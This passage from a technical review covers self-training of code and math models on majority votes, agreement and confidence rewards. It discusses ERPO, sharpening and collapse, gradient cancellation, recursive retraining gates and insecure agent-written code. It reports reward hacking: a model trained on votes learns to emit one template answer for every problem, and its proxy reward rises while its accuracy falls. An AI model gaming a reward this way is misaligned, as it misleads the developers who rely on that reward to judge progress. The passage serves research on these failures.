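shared failures. Two programs that each fail three of ten tests should therefore share 0.9 failures on average. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more than chance predicted, rising to 71.8% on edge cases such as the largest allowed input. This baseline treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the excess may come from hard tests and not from shared bugs.

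Samples from one model were the most alike. A vote among three of them achieved only 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and a vote among five achieved 24%. Votes among programs from different models achieved 44% in both cases. Changing the style of the prompt made little difference, even when the prompt asked for unconventional solutions. This is a reason to doubt that varied prompts alone can make one model's votes independent, although ConSelf's observations are more specific to each problem than the prompts in this study.

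These figures probably overstate the danger to agreement signals. Two programs can fail the same test with different outputs, and then they don't vote for each other. Nogueira and colleagues examined one grid problem on which 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they used totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored the layout. This shared mistake did not create one large group of agreeing programs. Many other shared failures were time-outs, which usually get no votes. The circle mistake is more dangerous because the condition has a yes-or-no answer, so programs that get it wrong also agree.

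Better models may not solve this. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, but their own samples still tended to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer as each other on multiple-choice questions. On science questions, *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. If the same is true of code, checking whether samples agree will miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

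### ERPO: penalising disagreement without rewarding agreement

Xu and colleagues designed a training method around the weakness they had measured. Their method, entropy-regularized rank-masked policy optimization (ERPO), starts like GRPO, comparing each program's agreement score with the average for its group. It then ranks the programs and ignores the higher-scoring half:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if program } i \text{ is in the top half} \\ A_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

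Here A_i is the ordinary GRPO value, which is usually negative in the bottom half. Training therefore makes low-agreement programs less likely and gives no direct reward to the most popular ones.

Penalties alone can make a model's output increasingly random, because they take probability away from some programs without directing it to better ones. ERPO limits this with a second loss:

$$L_H = \lambda\,\max(0,\; H - H_{\max})^2$$

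H is the model's average token entropy. The loss is zero until entropy passes the ceiling, H_max, and then grows quickly. Xu and colleagues set both λ and H_max to 0.5.

Xu and colleagues trained the models on LiveCodeBench's problem statements, without the answers, and tested them on the same problems. They compared ERPO with three other methods: ordinary GRPO with the agreement score as the reward, a method that penalised only programs with scores below 0.5, and GRPO with the public tests, which have trusted expected outputs.

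| Training | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 | Qwen3-4B, pass@16 | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |
| GRPO on agreement | 27.8% | 30.9% | 26.3% | 29.1% |
| Penalties below 0.5 only | 25.7% | 39.4% | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| GRPO on public tests | 33.8% | 35.4% | 32.1% | 37.1% |
| ERPO | 36.7% | 46.3% | 35.1% | 50.9% |

Rewarding agreement directly raised pass@1 by less than two points and lowered pass@16 by more than three. Using penalties alone increased variety but did not improve pass@1, and with the larger model, this run later collapsed as its entropy grew. ERPO improved both measures. Three repeated runs with the smaller model gave almost the same results. On three other sets of contest problems, average pass@1 rose from 13.8% to 25.4% without further training.

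Surprisingly, ERPO beat training on real tests. As with PFPO, part of the reason may be that there were too few real tests to catch every wrong program. Both models also ran with their extended reasoning mode switched off, so some of the gain may come from recovering an ability they already had.

Ignoring exactly half of the programs is not essential. With the smaller model, ignoring the top 25%, 50% or 75% all gave a pass@1 of 36% to 37%, while ignoring only the top 10% gave 29.8%. The entropy ceiling matters more for stability, and setting it too high led to early gains followed by a rapid decline. As with ConSelf's threshold, comparing different ceilings required trusted tests.

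ERPO also cannot recover a correct minority. In the median example, it would penalise the three correct programs because they disagree with the majority. But it rewards the wrong majority less strongly, and on problems this hard, most of the low-agreement programs it penalises are wrong.

Xu and colleagues limit their conclusions to contest-style problems and did not test the method on whole software projects. They report gains on two other sets of short tasks, including a rise in pass@1 from 35.5% to 39.2% on BigCodeBench. Programs in a project may depend on files, databases or other services, so running 16 versions under identical conditions takes much more work than it does for short tasks.

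### Insecure code that behaves normally

Some faults don't affect the output on ordinary inputs. A program can do everything its user asked and still let an attacker read private files or run commands. Unless one of the test inputs is an attack, an agreement signal can't distinguish secure versions from insecure ones.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often six leading coding agents write code that works but is insecure. They used 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, and the task descriptions did not mention security. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%. The benchmark deliberately uses situations where a vulnerability is possible and favours difficult ones, so these figures are not estimates for code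 in general.

In one task, the agent Kimi-K3 had to write a service that imports data from uploaded files. It used a standard file-reading function that also lets a file create arbitrary program objects, which an attacker can exploit. The agent wrote 33 checks of its own. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Two other agents used a safe version of the function. The safe and unsafe services handle ordinary files the same way, so comparing their outputs on those files would not have distinguished them.

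Comparing different models doesn't fully solve the problem. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests and found the same kinds of vulnerability in the same kinds of script. The six agents in the larger benchmark differed more, and on 44% of the tasks at least one of them wrote secure code. But on 62 of the 450 tasks only one agent did, so even a vote that separated secure from insecure code would have rejected the secure version.

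The models could often do better when asked for secure code. Adding one sentence with that request raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure by 16 to 22 percentage points for three of four agents, and by one point for the fourth. Most solutions still failed, and problems that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data to withhold, hardly improved.

Sanitizers can detect some hidden faults without expected outputs by making a program report memory errors and undefined operations as it runs. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) ran them on C++ solutions to contest problems and found violations in 9.3% of programs from three open models and 2.6% of human-written ones. The human solutions had already passed a contest's tests, but the odds of a violation were still about twice as high for the models after adjusting for code length and test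 results. The rates varied by at most 1.8 percentage points when the models wrote new solutions, so sampling again would not remove the problem. Sanitizers could add a useful penalty to an agreement signal, but they would not flag the unsafe import service, which has no memory error.

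## How updates strengthen a wrong majority, and when errors cancel

Training on majority votes can make a model more confident in a wrong answer at every step, and the effect is easy to calculate for a single problem. But real training updates one set of parameters for many problems at once, so mistakes on different problems can cancel.

### The odds of the majority answer

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. He and colleagues use this standard objective to work out what one training step does to the majority answer:

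$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

Here π_k is the model before the step, π is the model after it, and r(y) is the reward for output y. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new output probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π has a known formula, in which Z makes the probabilities add up to 1:

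$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With majority voting, r is 1 for outputs that match the majority and 0 for all others. The step therefore multiplies the probability of every majority output by e^(1/β) and leaves the rest alone until the rescaling. If the majority's total probability is p before the step and p* after it, then

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

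He and colleagues derived this for answers to math problems, but it also holds for programs if every program in the largest group gets a reward of 1. If the shares in the median example are the model's true probabilities and β is 1, each step multiplies the odds of the majority by e, or about 2.72.

| Step | Upper middle value (wrong) | Correct | Does not sort (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
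| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The calculation does not depend on whether a program is correct. The correct programs lose probability exactly as fast as the unsorted ones, and if the six majority programs had been right, the same changes in probability would have improved the model.

He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 if that answer stays the same throughout training and every update raises its probability by a meaningful amount. In the end the model produces only outputs that give the majority answer, in the same proportions as before training. This shift of probability towards outputs the model already favours is called sharpening.

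Real steps are smaller than those in the table, because one gradient update covers only part of the distance to the optimum. If an update covered a tenth of that distance, the first step would take the wrong majority from 0.60 to 0.62. He and colleagues checked the theorem on four mathematics problems, training on each one alone with 1,024 samples per step. The "majority" answer was simply the most common one, and it started with 7% to 15% of the samples. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps and was at least 98.5% by step 50.

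The assumption of a stable majority is safest with many samples. With only ten, a close second can win some rounds of voting by chance, and the updates then reinforce different answers until one gets clearly ahead.

The calculation also resets the reference model at every step. If the reference were always the original model, the wrong majority in the median example would stop at 0.80. In practice, a fixed reference gives little protection because developers tend to use very weak penalties or none. He and colleagues used no penalty by default, and adding one with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. At that strength, the formula allows the odds to grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰.

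He et al. argue that confidence rewards sharpen a model in the same way, but their full proof covers only majority voting. They sketch a proof for likelihood and similar rewards, and say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

In their main experiment, He and colleagues compared majority votes with true answers as the reward. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition mathematics problems, and tested it on problems from two American competitions, AIME and AMC. At first, training on votes worked at least as well as training on true answers. Later, the majority reward kept rising while test accuracy and the share of samples that received the right reward both fell. The majority reward is only a proxy for correctness, and a developer who could see only this number would have thought the model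 was still improving.

Taking more samples per problem makes the vote more reliable, but it also made the model collapse sooner. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. Splitting each batch into many tiny updates made the model collapse within 20 steps. Even the most stable settings only postponed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

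Larger models did not help either. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and in another model family, the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter one.

The same rise and fall occurs in code, at least with confidence rewards. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 contest problems. With real tests as the reward, it reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench after 100 steps. With token entropy, one of four confidence rewards, it reached 16.6% after 30 steps, but accuracy then stopped improving or fell with all four. It fell furthest with the self-certainty reward, to 9.3% by step 200. By step 100, average responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer with the confidence rewards,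 compared with 5,300 with real tests. The model had become more confident in both its right and wrong programs, so its confidence was a worse way to tell them apart.

Some of the damage was hard to undo. Jin and colleagues trained models on self-certainty, then for another 40 steps with real tests. The model switched at step 50 reached 15.1% accuracy, about the same as training on real tests from the beginning, but the one switched at step 105 reached only 12.0%. Models trained on the other three rewards recovered better. Jin and colleagues did not test majority voting, so their results support the general pattern but don't show how quickly votes over program outputs would fail.

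He and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, to see how individual answers changed. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. These runs used average log-probability as the reward, not a vote, so they are evidence about sharpening in general more than about majorities.

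### One answer for every problem

A model can raise the agreement among its answers by giving the same answer to every problem, which is simpler than settling on an answer to each one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, observed this in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on majority votes. On two of their three training sets, training on votes matched the peak performance of training on true answers. On DAPO, the hardest set, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps, to about 75% of what training on true answers eventually achieved, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by one template answer, almost regardless of the question.

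The reward is 1 whenever the samples agree, so this behaviour earns the maximum. Shafayat and colleagues point out that it may also be easier to learn than mathematics. The equivalent in code would be a program that ignores its input and always prints 0. Ten such programs would agree on every test input, so a plain majority reward would give them all full marks, whereas ConSelf's filter would drop the problem.

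Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy began to fall on a small labelled set. Using 1% of DAPO for this was enough to keep accuracy on other tests close to its peak, but it does require some true answers.
- They took the votes once, from the original model, and never updated them. This made training much more stable and did about as well as fresh votes.
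- They kept only the third of the problems on which the original model's samples agreed most. Training then stayed stable for three passes through the data and came close to training on true answers for the whole set.

The third remedy needs no labels and resembles ConSelf's entropy filter, although it also keeps problems on which all the samples agree.

Fixed votes help because the model can't change its own targets. If it starts giving the same answer everywhere, that answer no longer matches most of the votes. But fixed votes alone do not make training safe. In another experiment, He and colleagues sampled 1,024 problems once and made 1,024 updates on the same responses and votes. Agreement reached 100% and accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues kept the votes fixed but had the model write new responses, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

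### Why small training sets were safer

He and colleagues found that training on fewer problems made collapse less likely, although one might expect a smaller set to cause faster overfitting and an earlier collapse. They trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Runs with 128 or fewer problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using different random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. Training on 40 AMC problems was also stable, and accuracy improved both on those problems and on AIME.

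The most extreme test used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answer, yet accuracy on AIME and AMC improved.

He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, training on 32 problems had moved the model's output probabilities about half as far from the original as training on 512 had. Shafayat and colleagues, who also saw stable training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, suggest that training on a small set is stable because the samples soon agree on every problem. All of them then earn the same reward, so the updates shrink to nothing. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the samples still disagree, so training keeps pushing the model towards agreement.

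"Safe" here means that the model kept its general ability. In the extreme test, it still ended up with wrong answers to the problems it trained on, so a developer using this training to solve those problems would have made things worse.

It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to code. When Jin and colleagues trained on 279 LiveCodeBench problems with confidence rewards, performance still declined, though more slowly than on their full training set. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on those problems fell from 16% to 10%.

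### Using collapse to choose a model

Since models collapse at different speeds, He and colleagues propose using the speed as a test. Their "model collapse step" is the step at which fewer than 1% of samples receive the right reward. They tested seven models from three families, with settings chosen to speed up the collapse. The models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. Training all seven on true answers took 5.6 times as many tokens as the test.

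Although He and colleagues describe the test as label-free, the measure as they define it requires true answers, because they determine the right reward by comparing the vote with the true answer. A sudden jump in agreement, like the one Shafayat and colleagues saw, might serve as a substitute, but He and colleagues didn't test that. They also tested only seven models, all on mathematical problems.

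### How errors cancel in a batch

Some results are hard to explain if training on majority votes only sharpens the model's answers to each problem separately. The best-known comes from TTRL, the original form of test-time reinforcement learning with majority votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that TTRL raised a mathematics model's majority-vote accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 66.4% to 85.2%. Sharpening alone would not have changed this accuracy, because it leaves every majority answer the same.

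Wilson and colleagues argue that researchers should look at the whole batch. Each problem has a gradient, the direction in which it would move the model's parameters, and one training step adds up the gradients from many problems to make a single change. They estimated how much of the change in a problem's output came from its own gradient. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, the share was 0.1% to 0.4% for two Qwen3 models, and it was 0.8% for a Llama model with batches of 64. With batches of eight, the share was 3% to 30%.

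A wrong vote in a large batch therefore has little influence even on its own problem. In the first batch of 256 problems for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 76 of the problems that Wilson and colleagues could compare had a wrong majority. They calculated that the batch's update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76. The other problems in the batch were moving the model in a useful direction, almost as strongly as they would have with true labels.

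What matters is then how the wrong votes add up. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part that points in the same direction as the true-label update and a part at right angles to it, which they call misdirection. Its size relative to the true-label update, R, is given by

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share of them with a wrong majority. The typical size of one problem's error is s_e, and the typical size of its true-label gradient is s_g. The average alignment between two different problems is ρ_e for their errors and ρ_g for their true-label gradients. An alignment of 0 means they have no common direction.

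Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, the errors and gradients are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured. The formula then gives these values of R:

| Problems in the batch | Errors with no common direction (ρ_e = 0) | Errors as aligned as the true signal (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors push the parameters in random directions, so they largely cancel in a big batch while the useful signal adds up. Coherent errors push the parameters in a common direction, so they add up too, and no batch size can remove them.

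Majority-vote errors were close to the first case. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the average alignment between errors on different problems was at most 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards, compared with 0.007 to 0.022 for true-label gradients. Wilson and colleagues also compared the overall direction of the two updates on five models from the Qwen and Llama families. After correcting for noise from the limited sample of problems, they could not tell the two directions apart on any of the models.

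### Random and systematic label errors

Wilson and colleagues then corrupted true labels to compare the effects of the amount of error and its structure. In one version they flipped a share of the rewards at random, and in the other they flipped about the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct. The last column gives the cosine between each reward's expected update and the true-label update. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means training would move away from correct answers. Values slightly above 1 come from estimation noise.

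| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9.8% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty | not applicable | 0.90 |
| Response length alone | not applicable | −0.42 |

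Random errors slow training but do not corrupt it. If a share ε of the rewards flips at random, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its size, so at 30% only two-fifths of it remains. When the flips depend on length, even 10% does noticeable harm, because every mislabelled problem pushes the model towards the same error.

Self-certainty has a related weakness in that it favours a certain kind of response on every problem, partly according to length. When Wilson and colleagues controlled for length, its cosine rose from 0.54 to 0.96 on Qwen2.5-7B but fell on two Llama models, from 0.86 to 0.79 on one and from 0.88 to 0.76 on the other.

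Wilson and colleagues excluded problems from their main analysis if the samples were all correct or all wrong, which removed 92 of 256 problems on the 4-billion-parameter model. True labels give every sample on such a problem the same reward, so they produce no update. But majority voting still updates the model when every sample is wrong, provided the wrong answers differ. When the excluded problems were put back, the expected direction hardly changed, but the misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the size of the true-label update. Problems the model can't solve at all are therefore a larger source of noise than the main results suggest.

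### Where true labels stay ahead

Training on votes and training on true labels led to different results, even if the two updates point in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model each way, using the same problems in the same order, and tested both versions on MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| | Gain in single-sample accuracy | Accuracy of a vote over 64 samples |
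|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 74.7% |
| Trained on majority votes | 23.7 points | 77.2% |
| Trained on true labels | 26.2 points | 84.5% |

Votes accounted for most of the improvement in single answers but only about a quarter of the improvement in majority answers. Launer and colleagues saw a similar pattern in code.

Some wrong majorities became correct after training on votes. The original model's majority was wrong on 66 of the hardest test problems, and the trained model's majority was correct on 13 of them. That is 20%, compared with the 7% that Wilson and colleagues would expect from resampling alone. Only three of the 68 initially correct majorities became wrong. The model had not trained on these problems, so the corrections must have come from what it learned on others.

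A larger batch did not clearly close the gap. This may be partly because the errors are not perfectly random over time. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors at nine training steps and found an average alignment of 0.03 between steps, compared with 0.40 for true-label gradients and 0.001 for random rewards. The total error grew slightly faster than it would if each step's error pointed in a random direction. This makes little difference over nine steps, but a small tendency to point the same way could matter over a thousand.

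Wilson and colleagues also tested fixed votes from the original model, which had stabilised training for Shafayat and colleagues. At step 20, the fixed votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones (33% compared with 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for fresh votes. Fixed votes may therefore slow down a short training run, though they may be safer in a long one.

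### One problem or a whole batch

The sharpening theorem assumes that every update raises the probability of the current majority answer. The gradient study casts doubt on that assumption but doesn't contradict the theorem. The assumption is good when a model trains on one problem, as in the tests by He and colleagues. In a large batch of different problems, most of the change comes from the other problems, so the update can lower the probability of a wrong majority answer.

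He and colleagues saw signs of this. They picked six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong and trained on each one alone. Training made the model surer of its mistakes on one problem, but the model also began to solve two other problems it had been getting wrong.

The gradient study doesn't rule out collapse. Wilson and colleagues measured errors early in training, when they had little in common, but errors can become coherent later. The template answer that Shafayat and colleagues found is an extreme case, with the same mistake on every problem. Wilson and colleagues' runs on votes were also short, and the main one lasted 26 steps of 256 problems, or about 6,700 problems. The model that collapsed on DAPO had trained on roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems by the time it peaked. The models and settings differ, but the gradient study may well have stopped before collapse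 would have begun. Wilson and colleagues report that the randomness of their model's output rose sharply after step 15, but they did not analyse what followed.

All the training runs in the gradient study used a Qwen model, and Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve on mathematics even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Some of the improvement from wrong votes may therefore come from behaviors that almost any training would strengthen. The same applies to the Qwen model that improved after training on 32 wrong majorities.

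### Are bugs in code more coherent?

The studies of votes by He, Shafayat and Wilson and their colleagues are all about mathematics, and nobody appears to have repeated the gradient measurements on programs. The evidence on shared bugs does not settle whether errors in programs are coherent, meaning that mistakes on different problems push the model the same way. It concerns errors that recur across samples for one problem, which determine whether the vote on that problem is wrong. The circle mistake in the missile-defence programs was widely shared, but it may have little in common with the mistakes on other problems.

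Shared errors affect how many rewards are wrong. Suppose a model samples ten answers to a mathematics problem. Two samples give the same wrong answer, which wins the vote, one is correct, and the other seven all give different wrong answers. Those seven rightly get a reward of 0, so seven of the ten rewards are right even though the vote is wrong. TTRL's developers called this a "lucky hit". In the median example, only the unsorted program gets the right reward. Launer and colleagues blame a shortage of lucky hits for their limited gains on code.

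Their experiment is the most direct evidence on code, but it is a poor test of cancellation because the training batch size was only 8. In the gradient study, the common direction of the true-label gradients began to outweigh the differences between problems only at batch sizes of about 37 to 66, so errors in a batch of 8 would have had little chance to cancel. Accuracy on problems outside the training half still did not fall. The comparison by Xu and colleagues is no more decisive, because rewarding agreement raised pass@1 slightly but lowered pass@16.

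More than a third of PFPO's pseudo-tests had the wrong expected output, yet its first round of training did about as well as training on real tests. One would expect this if most of the errors had little in common, although using more tests per problem also helped.

However, some programming mistakes are habits that recur in many tasks, such as misreading "at most", forgetting the empty list or skipping necessary security checks. Chauhan and colleagues planted the misreading of "at most" in a model, and training on the model's own programs left it almost unchanged. Because they planted the error and used a narrow set of tasks, the result shows that a coherent error can survive this training, but not how common such errors are.

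Missing special cases could be a more ordinary example. The full leap-year rule is longer than the faulty one, and handling special cases generally makes code longer. If a model's majority answer omits special cases on many problems, voting will tend to reject longer correct programs and reward shorter wrong ones. These errors are very similar to the flips by length that did so much damage in the gradient study.

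Researchers could test this on programming problems that already have good tests by scoring the same samples both by majority vote and by the tests. They could then measure whether the differences between the two resulting updates point in the same direction across problems. Grouping the problems by type of bug would show whether this happens more with mistakes in special cases or security checks than with other bugs.

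## Retraining over several generations on the model's own code

Training on a reward updates the model after every batch, so mistakes can build up within a single run. Recursive retraining is a slower loop in which one version of a model writes a large collection of programs, the developer trains the next version on them, and that version writes the next collection. This can be deliberate, as in a laboratory experiment, or accidental, as when people publish AI-written code in public repositories that developers later use as training data.

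### Model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that several kinds of generative model got worse when each generation trained on the output of the one before, which they called model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage, in which the model loses the rare parts of the original data, and a later stage, in which its output narrows until it no longer resembles that data.

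Rare patterns can disappear by chance alone. Suppose one human-written program in 5,000 handles some unusual case, and each new model trains on 5,000 programs written by the previous one. Even if the first model writes such programs at exactly the same rate, there is a 37% chance that none of its 5,000 programs handles the case. The next model then has no example to learn from, and neither do its successors.

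This example assumes that generated programs replace the human-written ones. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers can add generated data to the human data instead. They proved that, for a simple regression model, error keeps growing with each generation if new data replace the old, but stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulate. In the example, the human-written program would stay in the training set, although its share would shrink as generated code was added.

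A model may stop improving even if the human data is kept. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, even when only 0.1% of the set is generated. This is consistent with the work on accumulation, because a model can stop improving without collapsing.

### Five rounds of retraining with different gates

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested recursive retraining on four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote programs from a fixed set of prompts, and a gate selected 5,000 of them. The model trained on these for 3,000 steps, then wrote the programs for the next round. Song and colleagues ran five rounds with each of these rules:

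- No gate: keep every program.
- Compile gate: keep programs that Python can compile, which mostly checks their syntax.
- Quality gate: keep programs that have at least 50 tokens and little repetition.
- Perplexity gate: write 20,000 programs and keep the quarter with the lowest perplexity according to the current model.
- Self-scoring gate: write 20,000 programs, have the model judge each as "good" or "bad", and keep the quarter for which it most strongly prefers "good".

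The compile and quality gates are fixed, while the other two change with the model.

A gate changes how often each program appears in the training data. Let p(c|x) be the probability that the model writes program c for prompt x, and r(x,c) the probability that the gate accepts it. The accepted programs then have the distribution

$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\,r(x,c)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)\,r(x,c')$$

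In the leap-year example, 30% of the model's programs are correct. If the gate accepts 80% of the correct programs and 20% of the wrong ones, the share of correct programs in the training data rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. If it accepts 80% of each, the share stays at 30%.

Song and colleagues prove the second case in general. If r(x,c) has the same value κ for every program the model might write, then Z(x) is also κ, because the probabilities add up to 1, and the two cancel to leave q equal to p. A gate that is equally likely to accept every program therefore has the same effect as no gate, apart from the number of programs the model has to write. They argue that self-review can drift towards this state as the model learns to accept code in its own style.

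On average, the best fit to a model's own output is the model itself, so ideal training without a gate would leave the model unchanged. Any decline has to come from a departure from that ideal, such as too few samples, altered sampling settings or imperfect training. The theorem therefore does not prove that training without a gate makes a model worse.

In the experiment, every model ended below its starting score under every rule. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval+.

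| Model | Start | No gate | Compile | Quality | Perplexity | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 15.9% |

Scores on MBPP+ also fell in every case. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder dropped from 23.8% to below 1% under all five rules.

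### Do the results favour outside checks?

Song and colleagues conclude that stable recursive training needs verification from outside the model. Their results show that these five rules were not enough, but not that outside checks work better. Self-scoring had the best final HumanEval+ result on three of the four models. On MBPP+, training without a gate had the best final result on StarCoder2 and Code Llama, and a fixed gate had the best on the other two.

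The ranking of the rules also changed from round to round. On all four models, the rule that led on HumanEval+ after round 4 no longer led after round 5. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 12.8% without a gate and 8.5% with self-scoring after round 4, but self-scoring was ahead after round 5. No gate raised the average HumanEval+ score over all four models and five rounds, which was 12.7% without a gate, 12.6% with self-scoring, and between 11.3% and 11.6% with the other three gates.

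Small differences could easily be due to chance, since Song and colleagues ran each combination only once. They also describe taking 200 samples per problem, but every HumanEval+ score matches a whole number of the 164 problems, as would happen if each model had attempted each problem once. The final scores for Qwen2.5-Coder correspond to 7 solved problems without a gate, 16 with the compile gate and 20 with self-scoring, so the two gates differ by only four problems.

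More importantly, neither fixed gate checked whether a program did what its prompt asked. The wrong leap-year function compiles and could also pass the quality gate. A gate with trusted tests would reject it, but Song and colleagues did not include one in this comparison.

The compile gate raised the share of programs that ran, a property close to the one it checked. In round 5 on Qwen2.5-Coder, 89.8% of the programs it let through passed an execution check, compared with 33.4% without a gate and 32.0% with self-scoring. Self-scoring was no better than chance at selecting programs that ran, which supports the concern about self-review. But the model trained on the programs selected by self-scoring still scored higher on HumanEval+ than the one trained with the compile gate, so the share of runnable programs didn't determine which model did better.

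The evidence that self-scoring came to approve programs regardless of quality is also incomplete. Song and colleagues point out that the approval scores rose while accuracy fell. But the gate always kept the top-scoring quarter of programs, so if every score rose by the same amount, it would still select the same ones. To show that the gate had stopped working, they would need to show that its ranking no longer separated better programs from worse ones.

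Song and colleagues also tried adding trusted data to execution-filtered programs, with 250 fresh, verified examples making up 5% of each round's training set. After five rounds, the model kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% with the same filter alone and 36% with no filtering. This is again a single comparison, but it provides no evidence that this much trusted data would stop the decline. The experiment doesn't test Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proposal to keep all the original data.

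Another study with a stricter gate found large gains. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a model trained for three rounds on its own programs, selected by a gate that required a clean launch. On four families of tasks held out from training, the share of programs that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 42.2%, and it rose every round in three repeated runs. The programs also improved in ways the gate didn't check. The tasks differed from those in the five-round study, so the results don't show how much of the difference between the two studies was due to the gate.

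### A large gain from one unfiltered round

Training a model on its own unchecked code doesn't always make it worse. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-30B-Instruct write one solution to each of about 10,000 contest problems, then trained it on those solutions. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, without running or checking any programs. On 131 LiveCodeBench problems, pass@1 rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Pass@5 rose from 53.5% to 71.6%, so the improvement went beyond greater consistency on problems the model could already solve.

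Five other models with 4 to 30 billion parameters gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 8.5 points on a larger, older set of 374 LiveCodeBench problems.

The sampling settings are central to the method. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.6, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/1.6 before rescaling, making unlikely tokens more likely. They then limited sampling to the 20 most likely tokens (top-k), and within those to the smallest group with at least 80% of the probability (top-p). For the final test, they lowered the temperature to 0.9 and kept both cutoffs.

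The earlier leap-year example with four possible tokens shows the effect. The century rule requires `and` at the third step.

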